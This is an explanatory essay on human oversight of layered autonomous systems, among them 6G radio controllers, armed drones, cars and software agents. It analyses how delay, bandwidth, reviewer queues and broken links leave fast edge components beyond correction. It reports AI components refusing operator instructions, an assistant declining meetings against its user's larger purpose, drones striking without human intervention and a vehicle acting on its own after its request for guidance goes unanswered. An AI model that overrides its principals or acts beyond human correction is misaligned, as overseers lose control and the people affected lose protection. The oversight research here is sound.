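# Human oversight of layered command systems whose edge components act faster than people can review

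## Layers of command and the people who oversee them

Engineers build many autonomous systems in layers. People at the top set goals and limits, often with the help of slow planning software, while small, fast components at the bottom sense their surroundings and act without waiting for approval. Some mobile networks, drones, cars and software assistants follow this pattern. Human oversight means that people can watch what the lower layers do and correct them when they go wrong. This gets hard when a component at the bottom can complete many actions before anyone above has read the first alert.

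*Reimagining RAN Automation in 6G* (Habib, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for sixth-generation (6G) mobile networks that divides control of the radio network among a strategic controller, a tactical controller and a scheduler beneath them. The strategic controller works at intervals longer than one second. It contains a language model that takes a human operator's instructions in ordinary sentences and selects which other programs to start. The tactical controller works at intervals between 10 milliseconds and one second, and divides radio capacity among classes of traffic. The scheduler, in the base-station equipment, allocates capacity to individual phones at every transmission interval, the network's shortest unit of time. In the two seconds an operator might need to read a warning, the tactical controller can run up to 200 cycles, and the scheduler far more.

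The strategic layer, at the top of the hierarchy, consists of people who set goals, limits and priorities, sometimes with the help of slow planning software. An edge component, such as the scheduler in the radio network, is a device or nearby computer that senses, decides and acts locally without waiting for the layers above. The middle layer turns broad goals into orders that several edge components can follow.

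Scout AI, an American defence start-up, has put the same structure into a weapon. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes a trial in California that began with a single command phrase. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) planned the mission. Models a tenth of that size, aboard a ground vehicle and its drones, then gave their own orders to the driving and flight software. Within minutes, a drone blew up a target truck without anyone intervening along the way.

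Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, start from John Michon's 1985 account of driving, in which a driver plans the trip, chooses manoeuvres, and works the wheel and pedals, with each level constraining the one below. In an ordinary car, one person handles all three levels. Automation divides them between the person and the machine, so corrections have to be passed from one to the other.

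Software may also refuse an operator's instruction. In the 6G design, it checks each instruction before carrying it out. For example, it refuses a request for more capacity for one class of traffic if it forecasts that another class will dominate the next few minutes and the favoured class is already meeting its service targets. Habib and colleagues report 88.5% accuracy in ruling out harmful instructions, which leaves roughly one judgement in nine wrong. When no operator is present, other agents repair faults by themselves and restore performance to about 90% of its earlier level.

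### Why decisions move to the edge

Speed is the obvious reason to make decisions at the edge. *Beyond Scaling* (Tian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for personal software agents, which commonly take 50 to 100 actions in a row to complete a task. A remote model adds 200 to 500 milliseconds of network delay to each action, or 10 to 50 seconds of network delay per task. Delay can also make information out of date, since a satellite may have entered a different state by the time a distant model receives its fault data.

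Privacy and cost also favour running agents locally. An agent that reads someone's private files exposes less if the files never leave the device, and running a model on a computer the user already owns incurs no fee per request. Local processing saves the energy needed to send data to a data centre, but on a phone or satellite every extra call to a model drains the battery and produces heat. Tian and colleagues concede in their position paper that small models are worse at open-ended reasoning and lack the broad knowledge that lets large models recover from their own mistakes.

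Armed forces have a simpler reason, which is that communication links fail. Most unmanned systems need a continuous connection to an operator. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), most of them crash or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts that connection. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that most future operations will take place with poor or no connectivity.

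One response is to leave out the communication link altogether. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted Russian V2U drones found no communication parts for operator control, but enough onboard computing to run perception and decision software. From this and the drones' behaviour in battle, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* infers that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous system, and has kept using it despite civilian casualties. The people who launch such a drone cannot control it once it is in the air. Such drones are not yet the norm. The AI news site Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* said that no weapon in use was fully autonomous, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* finds that drone autonomy still requires significant pilot involvement.

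*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes a trade-off between running AI models remotely and running them on the drone. The most capable models need more memory and power than a small drone can carry, so the drone has to reach them over a link that an enemy can jam or exploit. A small model on board needs no link and responds quickly, but it cannot handle many complex battlefield decisions. Even with a good connection, the large models are too slow for many fast drone tasks and have not yet been shown to work reliably in changing conditions. GovAI expects militaries to mix the two approaches, with sophisticated autonomy arriving first through remote computing and on a few large, expensive aircraft. If current trends hold, it will take at least one to three years before most drones can carry a model as capable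 as today's best, though this estimate considers only whether the model would fit.

The drones that people can least correct in flight are therefore, for now, also the ones with the narrowest judgement on board. Better onboard models will widen that judgement but will not restore the communications link.

OpenAI treats dependence on a communications link as a safeguard. Transformer reports that the company's agreement with the US Department of War commits it to keeping its models in the cloud and off edge devices, on the reasoning that a weapon acting independently needs its model on board. This reasoning fits a weapon with one model better than a layered system, because in a hierarchy like Scout AI's, a remote model could plan the mission and leave the strike to smaller models on the drones.

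### In, on and over the loop

"Human in the loop" covers very different jobs because the phrase comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts, and to machine learning, where people's responses become training data.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify oversight roles by the person's causal role in the decision. A person is in the loop if the system cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, which they call a gate. A person is on the loop, acting as a switch, if the system proceeds by default but the person can still stop or change the result.

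Their example is a car. It asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so for lane changes the driver is in the loop. It picks its own route around traffic and the driver may override it, so for routing the driver is on the loop. It also brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to step in, though the driver may be able to adjust beforehand how readily it brakes. There the driver is over the loop: a person sets goals and limits in advance and inspects results afterwards. (Baum and Laux file this under "on the loop" and call it anticipatory; other writers give it its own name.)

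On an older scale of automation that Baum and Laux discuss, one level has the computer act if the human approves (a gate), and the next gives the human a limited time to veto before the computer acts (a switch). If that time is too short, the switch still exists but nobody can use it. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a person is on the loop only if some possible intervention would prevent or alter the outcome. A driver during automatic emergency braking doesn't meet that definition, however closely they are watching.

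Each position has a known weakness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high, people who watch become less vigilant over time, and review from above catches individual harm late. Designers therefore require approval only at some steps. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found human approval in 36% of the control loops in a public collection for coding agents, mostly at steps that were destructive or financial, or that involved live or outside systems. Requiring approval at those steps is sensible, provided they can wait for a person to respond.

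*Humanwashing* (2026) objects to all the "loop" phrases because they confuse two kinds of loop. Keeping a colleague in the loop means sending them information, whereas an engineer's control loop also carries instructions back to the machinery. For example, a radio network operator may have an excellent live display, and so a complete information loop, but be unable to get an instruction to the scheduler before it acts.

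### Meaningful human control

The debate turned to the term "meaningful human control" partly because of dissatisfaction with describing oversight in terms of loops. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) recounts that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and that within a year it was central to United Nations talks. States still have not agreed on a definition. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 they gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, without settling whether it would be legally binding.

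In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave a philosophical account of the term that sets two necessary conditions. One of these, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would have changed to match if those reasons or facts had been different. Good results alone do not satisfy this condition. The paper's example is an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The condition applies "no matter how many system levels, models, software, or devices" stand between a person and the effect.

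The other condition, tracing, requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design or use who understood what the system could do and their own moral responsibility for it. That person need not have been acting at the time. A drunk driver, for example, is responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink. Airline pilots normally defer to the collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, so much of their responsibility lies in checking beforehand that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do, or in relying reasonably on others who checked.

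Neither condition requires a human in the loop, which makes the account attractive for fast machines. But it leaves open whose reasons count, and which ones. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio answer by ranking reasons by how close they are to the act, from "proximal" reasons such as "brake now" to "distal" ones such as "get home safely".

They apply the ranking to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on partial autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time, so it tracked his immediate reasons well enough. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and nothing in the car served that wish once he stopped paying attention. For instance, it did not slow down and pull over when he ignored its warnings.

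Software agents can fail in the same way without any crash. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an assistant that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. Having her approve every reply would defeat its purpose. Yet over a week it might decline one student meeting after another, each for a defensible reason but without considering the larger purpose of the meetings, and leave her students without supervision.

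Delay is harder to fit into this account. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mention a vehicle on Mars that responds faithfully to a driver on Earth, but about 14 minutes late. They correctly observe that the lag leaves their ranking of reasons intact. But the driver in their example wants to steer away from a crater, and the vehicle may drive into it before it responds.

### When a hierarchy can still correct itself

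The strategic layer of a command hierarchy has the formal right to overrule the edge, but it may not be able to do so in practice. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that involving a person guarantees little when the system runs at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists causal power, the ability to intervene in ways that influence what the system does, among the requirements of effective oversight. In a layered system, the intervention must also take effect before the damage from an edge component's wrong action becomes permanent. That is possible only if correction time, the whole interval from detecting the fault to carrying out the new order, is shorter than time to harm, the interval from the start of the wrong action until nobody can undo its damage.

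There are four competing views on what to do when edge components act too fast for people to review. One is that people can keep control by setting goals and limits in advance, as officers do under mission command, where superiors state the purpose and subordinates choose the means. Another is that fast autonomy should be restricted because human review of it becomes a formality. A more technical proposal is to have fast automatic supervisors enforce human-set limits on edge components at machine speed. The most sceptical view is that human correction often does more harm than it prevents. Much of the disagreement is about four questions of fact: whether limits set in advance hold when the unexpected happens, whether people at the top can notice a fault and act in time, whether fast local actions combine into failures of the whole system, and whether edge components accept correction when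 communication links and information are poor.

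## How delay, bandwidth and attention limit correction from above

The clock on a correction starts when an edge component begins a wrong action. A sensor, a program or a person has to detect the fault and report it upwards. The report waits until a reviewer is free, the reviewer decides what to do, and the order travels back down for the edge component to carry out. Written out in these steps, the condition that correction time be shorter than time to harm is

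$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{report}} + t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Satisfying the inequality only gets the order there in time. It doesn't make the reviewer's decision a good one.

Two recent proposals for governing software agents contain parts of this test. *SARC* (2026) compares the expected wait for a human operator with the action's "reversibility window", the time within which someone can undo the action without extra cost. If the wait is longer, it calls the request for help "structurally too slow". *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) divides the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the ratio is below one, people cannot approve each action. Neither test includes every term, so a system could pass both and still fail because nobody detected the fault soon enough.

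A designer can also give people time to review an action by holding it until someone approves it. The worked example in *SARC* is a purchasing agent that suspends any order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds and cancels it if no manager has answered by then. A ten-minute delay rarely matters for a purchase, but the delay itself causes harm when a car needs to brake or a scheduler has to allocate radio capacity immediately.

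Making actions reversible lengthens the time before harm occurs, but reversible mistakes still accumulate. At its fastest, the tactical controller in the 6G design would run 6,000 more cycles during a one-minute correction, and someone might then have to undo what it did in all of them.

### How long the steps take

For equipment on Earth, the network often accounts for a small part of the total delay. Tian and colleagues' figure of 200 to 500 milliseconds for each call to a remote model covers only the network. Chen (2026), in *Rethinking AI Hardware*, puts the usual round trip for cloud systems at one to three seconds. In a simulation of a three-layer agent, Chen assumes average response times of 5.5 milliseconds for the bottom reflex layer, 155 milliseconds for a small model on the device and 1,920 milliseconds for a large model in the cloud. These figures were not measured, and Chen concedes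 that real delays have longer tails. On these assumptions, the reflex layer could finish about 350 consecutive actions in the time the cloud model takes to return one answer.

Running a model next to the sensor avoids the delay of sending data elsewhere, but the model itself can still be slow to respond. *SAT-Edge-Agent* (He and Xu, 2026) presents an agent for satellites that finds objects such as aircraft in images and describes them in words. In tests on low-power hardware on the ground, the detector took 0.86 seconds for one image and 1.51 seconds for two. The agent's written answer began after 16 seconds for one image and 29 seconds for two, and was complete after about 29 and 61 seconds. He and Xu call the delays before the first word unsuitable for time-critical control. They recommend that time-sensitive software read the detector's output directly and treat the written answer as an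 optional aid for the operator. Other machines can then receive the detections within a second or two, well before the person overseeing them can read the agent's description.

Over long distances, the speed of light sets a minimum delay for correction. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example of the vehicle and the crater, a signal takes 14 minutes each way between Earth and Mars, so the report and the order together take 28 minutes, plus the time people need to decide.

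How long people take to respond depends on how much thought the task requires. The reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves takes about 10 milliseconds, and following a moving object by sight takes about 100 (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2019, *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*). Taking back control of a partly automated car takes seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that in one collection of 520 cases the average across studies was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeover times also have a long upper tail, so a system that allows only the average time gives many drivers too little.

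Those figures stop at the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* instead timed drivers until they pressed a takeover button, and then until they regained control of the vehicle. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and press the button, and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. In the slowest of the 540 samples, that second step took 21.2 seconds.

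Some cars on the road allow far less time than this. In the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars that were about to drift out of their lane warned their drivers only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds beforehand. An average driver needs about five times as long. Liang and colleagues find that outcomes improve when drivers get somewhat more time than they need but worsen when they get far too much, partly because drivers can mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm.

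### Errors that grow while the order travels

Some errors stay the same size until someone corrects them, but others grow by themselves, as when a stick balanced on a palm falls faster the further it leans. If an error doubled every two seconds, for example, it would grow by a factor of $2^{\tau/2}$ during a delay of $\tau$ seconds. A 3-second delay would multiply it by 2.8, a 10-second delay by 32, and a 60-second delay by about a billion.

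No real error keeps doubling for a whole minute, because the drone hits the ground or the fuse blows long before that. The factor of a billion only means that nobody can correct this error after a minute. A reviewer as quick as an average driver could still correct it, provided that the machine can survive an error 2.8 times as large as the one first detected.

Better sensors add little time for review when an error grows exponentially. If the error doubles every two seconds, detecting it at half the size gives the reviewer two more seconds, and detecting it at a thousandth of the size gives only about 20.

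Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, show that a cleverer controller can't escape this kind of growth. They consider an unstable system whose deviations grow at rate $p$, with total delay $\tau$ between measuring and acting. In the worst case, the closed loop amplifies errors of measurement by at least

$$e^{p\tau}$$

whatever the controller does. For the error that doubles every two seconds, $p$ is about 0.35 per second, so the formula gives the same 2.8 for a 3-second delay.

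In stick balancing, $p$ depends on the length of the stick, and shorter sticks fall faster. Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as a typical human delay. Putting round numbers into their formula, a light stick 1.5 metres long has a minimum amplification of about 2.6, and a stick a quarter as long has one of about 6.5. (This is easy to check at home with a broom and a pencil.)

The formula also has a term for where the person looks. Watching a point two-thirds of the way up the stick or higher adds no penalty. Watching a point one-third of the way up multiplies the minimum amplification by almost six. For the longer stick, this is a larger effect than that of the delay. People who supervise machines through a display face a similar problem if the display shows a quantity that barely changes while the machine is going wrong.

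### How little information a correction needs

Control theorists have also worked out the least information that can keep a growing error in check. Suppose an error multiplies by $\lambda$ at each time step, and a digital link carries $R$ bits per step from the sensor to the controller. The data-rate theorem states that some scheme can keep the error under control if and only if

$$R > \log_2 |\lambda|$$

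Each time the error doubles, the range of states the system might be in also doubles. One bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, halves that range. The link therefore has to deliver more than one bit for each doubling.

Correcting the error that doubles every two seconds therefore requires just over 0.5 bits per second. These requirements add up, so correcting a hundred independent errors of this kind would require about 50 bits per second. By comparison, Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* gives roughly 8 million bits per second for high-quality video. The link's raw capacity is often not the tightest limit.

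Mathematicians proved versions of the theorem under different assumptions. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, explain that Tatikonda and Mitter treated a link with a fixed rate and disturbances of limited size. Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, kept the fixed rate but allowed disturbances of unlimited size, including Gaussian noise.

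Nakahira and colleagues put delay and data rate into one formula, for a simpler system whose errors persist but don't grow by themselves. If each disturbance has a size of at most one, the worst-case error is at least

$$\max(0, T) + \frac{1}{2^R - 1}$$

Here $T$ is the total delay minus any advance warning, counted in control steps, and $R$ is the number of bits per step. The second term equals 1 with one bit per step and about 0.03 with five, so adding more bandwidth after that barely reduces the error. But every extra step of delay adds one unit of error. When four people steered along a winding trail on a screen, with artificial delay and coarsened steering, the errors from delay and limited bandwidth added up roughly as the formula predicts.

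Advance warning makes a slow layer useful. A mountain biker sees a bend before reaching it and can use slow, detailed vision to plan the turn, while fast reflexes handle bumps the rider feels only on hitting them. The nerve that serves the eye-steadying reflex correspondingly has about 20,000 relatively thick, fast fibres, while the optic nerve has about a million thin, slow ones. A layered command system can divide its work in the same way, with people handling whatever they can see coming. The comparison supports layering but doesn't solve the problem of surprises, which the fast layer must handle alone.

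The data-rate theorem also assumes that the controller knows exactly how the error grows, that both ends of the link share a code that wastes no bits, and that every bit arrives intact. No human reviewer meets all of these conditions. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) drops the exact model and finds that the required rate then depends on how uncertain the model is. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, by Sahai and Mitter, shows that over many noisy links, very large errors are much more common than a bell curve would suggest, even with the best controller, so a link's average capacity is the wrong measure to check.

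A human reviewer's task is harder than locating a known error, because the reviewer may not know which quantity has gone wrong, whether the alert is genuine or what the machine was trying to do, and has to learn all this from the same screen. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second. For example, an expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second, and each character carries about one bit of information. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the 10-bit figure as contested. Zheng and Meister's own table gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech.

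Even with the higher figures, delay remains a problem for the reviewer. At five bits a word, a 300-word incident report contains about 1,500 bits and takes 33 to 54 seconds to read. The reader takes in information at least 50 times as fast as the theorem requires for the hypothetical error, but that error doubles at least 16 times before the reader finishes the report.

### One reviewer, many machines

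A reviewer who oversees many machines adds waiting time to every correction, and the waiting time climbs steeply as the reviewer's spare time runs out. For illustration, suppose that forty machines each ask for help about once every ten minutes, at random moments, and that a single reviewer needs 12 seconds on average to deal with a request. Four requests arrive per minute and the reviewer can handle five. In the standard model of a queue with one server, the mean time from request to answer is

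$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is now the number of requests per minute and $\mu$ is the number the reviewer can handle. For forty machines the result is one minute, of which 48 seconds is waiting. The reviewer is idle a fifth of the time, but requests bunch together by chance, and nobody can save up the idle moments for the busy ones.

| Machines | Requests per minute | Share of reviewer's time | Mean time to an answer |
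|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20% | 15 seconds |
| 30 | 3 | 60% | 30 seconds |
| 40 | 4 | 80% | 1 minute |
| 45 | 4.5 | 90% | 2 minutes |
| 48 | 4.8 | 96% | 5 minutes |
| 60 | 6 | 120% | no limit: the backlog never clears |

Going from forty machines to forty-eight multiplies the delay by five, to five minutes. By the formula *SARC* gives for any number of reviewers, a second reviewer would cut that to about 16 seconds. Staffing and the rules for when a machine must ask for review therefore have to be set together, as *SARC* recommends.

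Many answers can also arrive too late even when the average wait is shorter than the time to harm. With forty machines, the average wait is one minute, but about one request in twenty takes more than three. If time to harm is two minutes, about one request in seven gets its answer too late. Comparing the mean wait with the reversibility window, as *SARC* does, would miss these late answers.

The model assumes that requests arrive independently and at the same rate however many are waiting. If each machine stops until it has an answer, the backlog can't exceed the size of the fleet, but with sixty machines at least ten would be idle on average. Requests that arrive together cause longer delays than the table suggests. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 led many of Waymo's robotaxis to send requests at about the same time. If one event made all forty machines ask at once, the last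 would wait eight minutes. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from trials of a single robot that ten robots learning manipulation tasks would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time, but notes that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

Giving the reviewer an AI assistant may not shorten the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows with a mathematical model that AI help can reduce the average human time per task and still lengthen the average wait, because the AI's occasional bad drafts take a long time to fix. In the forty-machine example, suppose that 95% of requests take the reviewer 5 seconds with an assistant and the other 5% take 105 seconds. The reviewer's average time per request falls from 12 seconds to 10, but the mean time to an answer rises from 60 seconds to about 68.

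The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers don't get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who does, and who drifts towards approving everything as requests accumulate. In the model, sending every action for review is less safe than sending a selection. Because this result comes from a model and not from experiments on reviewers, it shows that the effect is possible but not when it begins for a real person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause its low-priority agents or add reviewers. Slowing down keeps correction possible but gives up some of the speed that led engineers to move decisions to the edge.

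Robotics researchers have a simpler estimate of how many machines one person can run, which they call fan-out:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. With ten minutes of neglect time and 12 seconds of interaction time, fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, is 51. In the queue model, however, requests wait five minutes with only 48 machines. The fan-out formula gives an upper limit that an operator could reach only if each robot needed attention just as the operator finished with the previous one.

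Measured values are much lower. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a simulated search task in which the benefit of extra robots shrank after about eight, though the researchers who ran it thought the number depended heavily on the task. For a search-and-rescue exercise, *Plan or not* (2014) calculated a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan for themselves and 1.66 for those that could not.

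*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* notes that an operator can command more robots by giving one order to a whole group. A mistaken order then reaches every robot in the group.

The right number of machines per operator also depends on the operator's job. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a fleet of robot arms that call on a person to demonstrate the difficult parts of a task. It recommends enough arms to keep that person constantly busy, which means at least one more than the ratio of the person's working rate to the machines'. An arm waiting for a demonstration loses only time, but the same target would be a mistake for oversight because waits for review grow without limit as the reviewer's idle time approaches zero.

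With forty machines and a network round trip of half a second, the network accounts for less than 1% of the time between request and answer. Adding a second reviewer or reducing how often the machines send requests would help orders arrive in time, but a faster connection would make little difference.

### When the link breaks

All of these calculations assume a working link. A link that fails occasionally can still support control, but the length of each failure matters as much as the total. Minero and colleagues extend the data-rate theorem to links whose capacity varies at random between blocks of time. For a link that is either perfect or dead for a whole block, their condition for keeping the average squared error finite is that the share of dead blocks, multiplied by the square of the error's growth during one block, stays below one. If the error doubles every two seconds, the link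 may be dead for just under a quarter of the time with two-second blocks, but for less than 0.1% of the time with ten-second blocks.

The CAP theorem, a result about distributed databases, is a useful analogy for a component that has lost all contact. Eric Brewer conjectured it, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it in 2002. They showed that when data is stored on several computers, no system can guarantee both consistency and availability while messages between the computers are failing to arrive. Consistency means that every reading returns the latest value written, and availability means that every request to a working computer gets an answer.

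The proof starts with a network split into two halves that can't communicate. Someone writes a new value in one half, and then someone in the other half asks for the value. The computer there has received nothing from the first half since the split, so it has no way to detect the change. It can either return the old value or wait for an update and possibly never answer.

An order from the strategic layer is like the new value, and an edge component checking its orders before acting is like the request. Suppose people withdraw permission for a strike after the link to the drone has failed. The drone can't tell whether the permission still stands, so it must either stop or act on old orders.

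The analogy is loose in places. A database that returns an old value has broken its guarantee, but a drone's old orders may still be right, and its sensors can detect some of what has changed. "Stopping" also means different things for different machines. A ground robot can usually stand still, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying.

Designers can choose in advance which side of the trade-off to give up. *SARC* requires an agent to treat an unanswered request as a refusal, because a system that proceeds when nobody answers has no human check when reviewers are busiest. Giving orders an expiry time is a compromise. In Chen's three-layer design, every message between layers carries a deadline, after which the system discards it, so a late correction can't take effect in a situation that has since changed. Permissions could also expire. If each lasted 60 seconds unless the strategic layer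 renewed it, a component that lost contact could act on old orders for at most a minute. But a link failure longer than that would stop every component that depended on the link, including those working correctly.

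## The view that people keep control by setting goals and limits in advance

Supporters of advance control want people to make most of their decisions before an edge component starts operating. People would choose its goals and operating limits (the bounds of place, time, target, force or permission within which it may act alone), and it would do the rest at its own speed. For example, a permission that expires after 60 seconds still controls a drone that has lost its link, because someone chose the 60 seconds before the drone took off. On this view, reviewing every action applies human judgement at the wrong stage, and a faster edge component does not weaken human control as long as it stays within its limits.

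### How a slow layer controls a fast one

Control engineers have the most exact version of this idea. In *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) describe a pattern found in aircraft, robots, power grids and the human nervous system. A slow top layer sets the mission, a middle layer plans a path, and a fast bottom layer works the motors or control surfaces to follow it.

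In an aircraft's control system, the bottom layer has to correct an unstable aircraft at high frequency, so it can use only simple rules. Planning a route takes longer calculations, so the middle layer does it less often. The two layers exchange very little information. The middle layer sends down a reference trajectory, which is the path the aircraft should follow, and the bottom layer sends back the tracking error, which is the gap between that path and the aircraft's actual position. The middle layer doesn't receive or need a record of each rudder movement.

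Matni and colleagues derive the layers from the single problem of finding a control rule that completes the mission and always keeps the system within the safe region. That problem is usually too hard to solve whole, so they give each layer its own copy of the quantities it shares with its neighbour. The copies don't have to agree exactly, but the layers keep the disagreement small. The tracking error is one such disagreement.

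The top layer can also use a much coarser model than the bottom one. In one example, a wheeled robot has to visit a small circle and then a corner. The top layer divides the floor into a grid of 14 by 14 squares and plans moves from one square to the next. Squares don't fit a circle exactly, so the squares that count as the target cover less area than the circle. This excludes some acceptable positions but includes no wrong ones.

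A tracking error is harmless only if the planner has left room for it. *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much room is needed. The planner uses a simplified model in which the robot's acceleration can change instantly. The real robot can change its acceleration only at a limited rate, so it drifts off the path whenever the plan changes direction. In a simulated maze, a robot strayed into the unsafe area even though its planned path was safe.

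Their solution begins with a measure of the mismatch between plan and robot. They construct a tracking controller that shrinks the mismatch whenever it exceeds a constant $\gamma$ times the size of the planner's current command. If plan and robot start out matched, the distance between them at any of the fast controller's time steps is at most

$$\varepsilon = \gamma \, u_{\max}$$

where $u_{\max}$ is the largest command the planner may give. The harder the planner may push, the further the robot may stray.

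The planner treats every wall as if it were thicker by $\varepsilon$. If the plan keeps at least $\varepsilon$ away from the real walls, and the robot stays within $\varepsilon$ of the plan, the robot can't cross them. The planner must also leave the motors some spare capacity for the tracking controller's corrections.

The narrowest corridor in the maze is 0.75 units wide. When the fast controller acts twice a second, $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.23, so a margin of $\varepsilon$ along both walls leaves the planner a strip at least 0.29 wide. If the fast controller slows to once a second, the same rate as the planner, $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.83, which leaves no strip and makes the mission impossible. The planner can keep control in this maze only because the fast controller acts more often than it does.

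The theorem holds only under strict conditions. Both models must be linear, so doubling a command doubles its effect, and they must be compatible in a technical sense. The controller must measure the robot's full state directly, nothing may disturb the robot, and the planner's margins must leave some room. Even then, the theorem guarantees a safe position only at the planner's time steps, which came once a second in the maze. The simulated robot also stayed safe between those steps.

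A gust of wind or a faulty sensor breaks these conditions, and Matni and colleagues call uncertainty an important open problem for layered control in general. The theorem is also difficult to apply to other edge components. An engineer can calculate $\varepsilon$ for a robot in a corridor, but it isn't clear what distance $\varepsilon$ would measure for a software agent that answers letters.

### People in the slow layer

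Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines, divided the supervisor's job into five functions, which Baum and colleagues apply to software agents. The supervisor plans the task, teaches the plan to the machine, monitors its work, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Only monitoring and intervening have to keep pace with the machine. Planning and teaching happen before it starts and learning happens after it stops, so a person can spend hours on any of them. Baum and colleagues conclude that when an agent is fast, the substantive work of supervising it shifts to these three functions.

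The management writer Peter Drucker recommended that managers treat human subordinates similarly, by setting goals and constraints, leaving them alone while they work, and assessing the results. But a manager can ask a subordinate whether they see why a task matters, and correct a misreading on the spot. Staff also absorb many of an organisation's aims without anyone writing them down. Baum and colleagues argue that people can't rely on either safeguard with a software agent, so they have to spell out purposes that a human colleague would pick up.

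Armies have to delegate in this way when a unit may lose touch with headquarters. Their method, mission command, goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army and is now NATO's general philosophy of command. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending it to machines. They want "meaningful human command" to replace meaningful human control, which they understand as direct oversight with the ability to step in. Such control needs a continuous link, which an enemy can attack, and gives up the speed that made the machine worth having.

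They consider whether machines can meet six principles that recur in Western doctrine, and revise the conclusions Robert Bunker reached in a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In some cases | Yes, in the form of functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | In some cases | Yes |
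| Mission orders | In some cases | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | In some cases | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

A machine can't trust its commander, so trust runs only from the commander to the machine. Proponents of this view use "shared understanding" to mean that the machine has a working model of the mission, its constraints and the commander's intent. They don't assume that it understands these things as a person would.

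They support the four more favourable verdicts with a story about an imaginary robotic vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, adding 2% to 3%. A fallen tree then blocks the way, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance that doesn't get through, then takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the report finally arrives.

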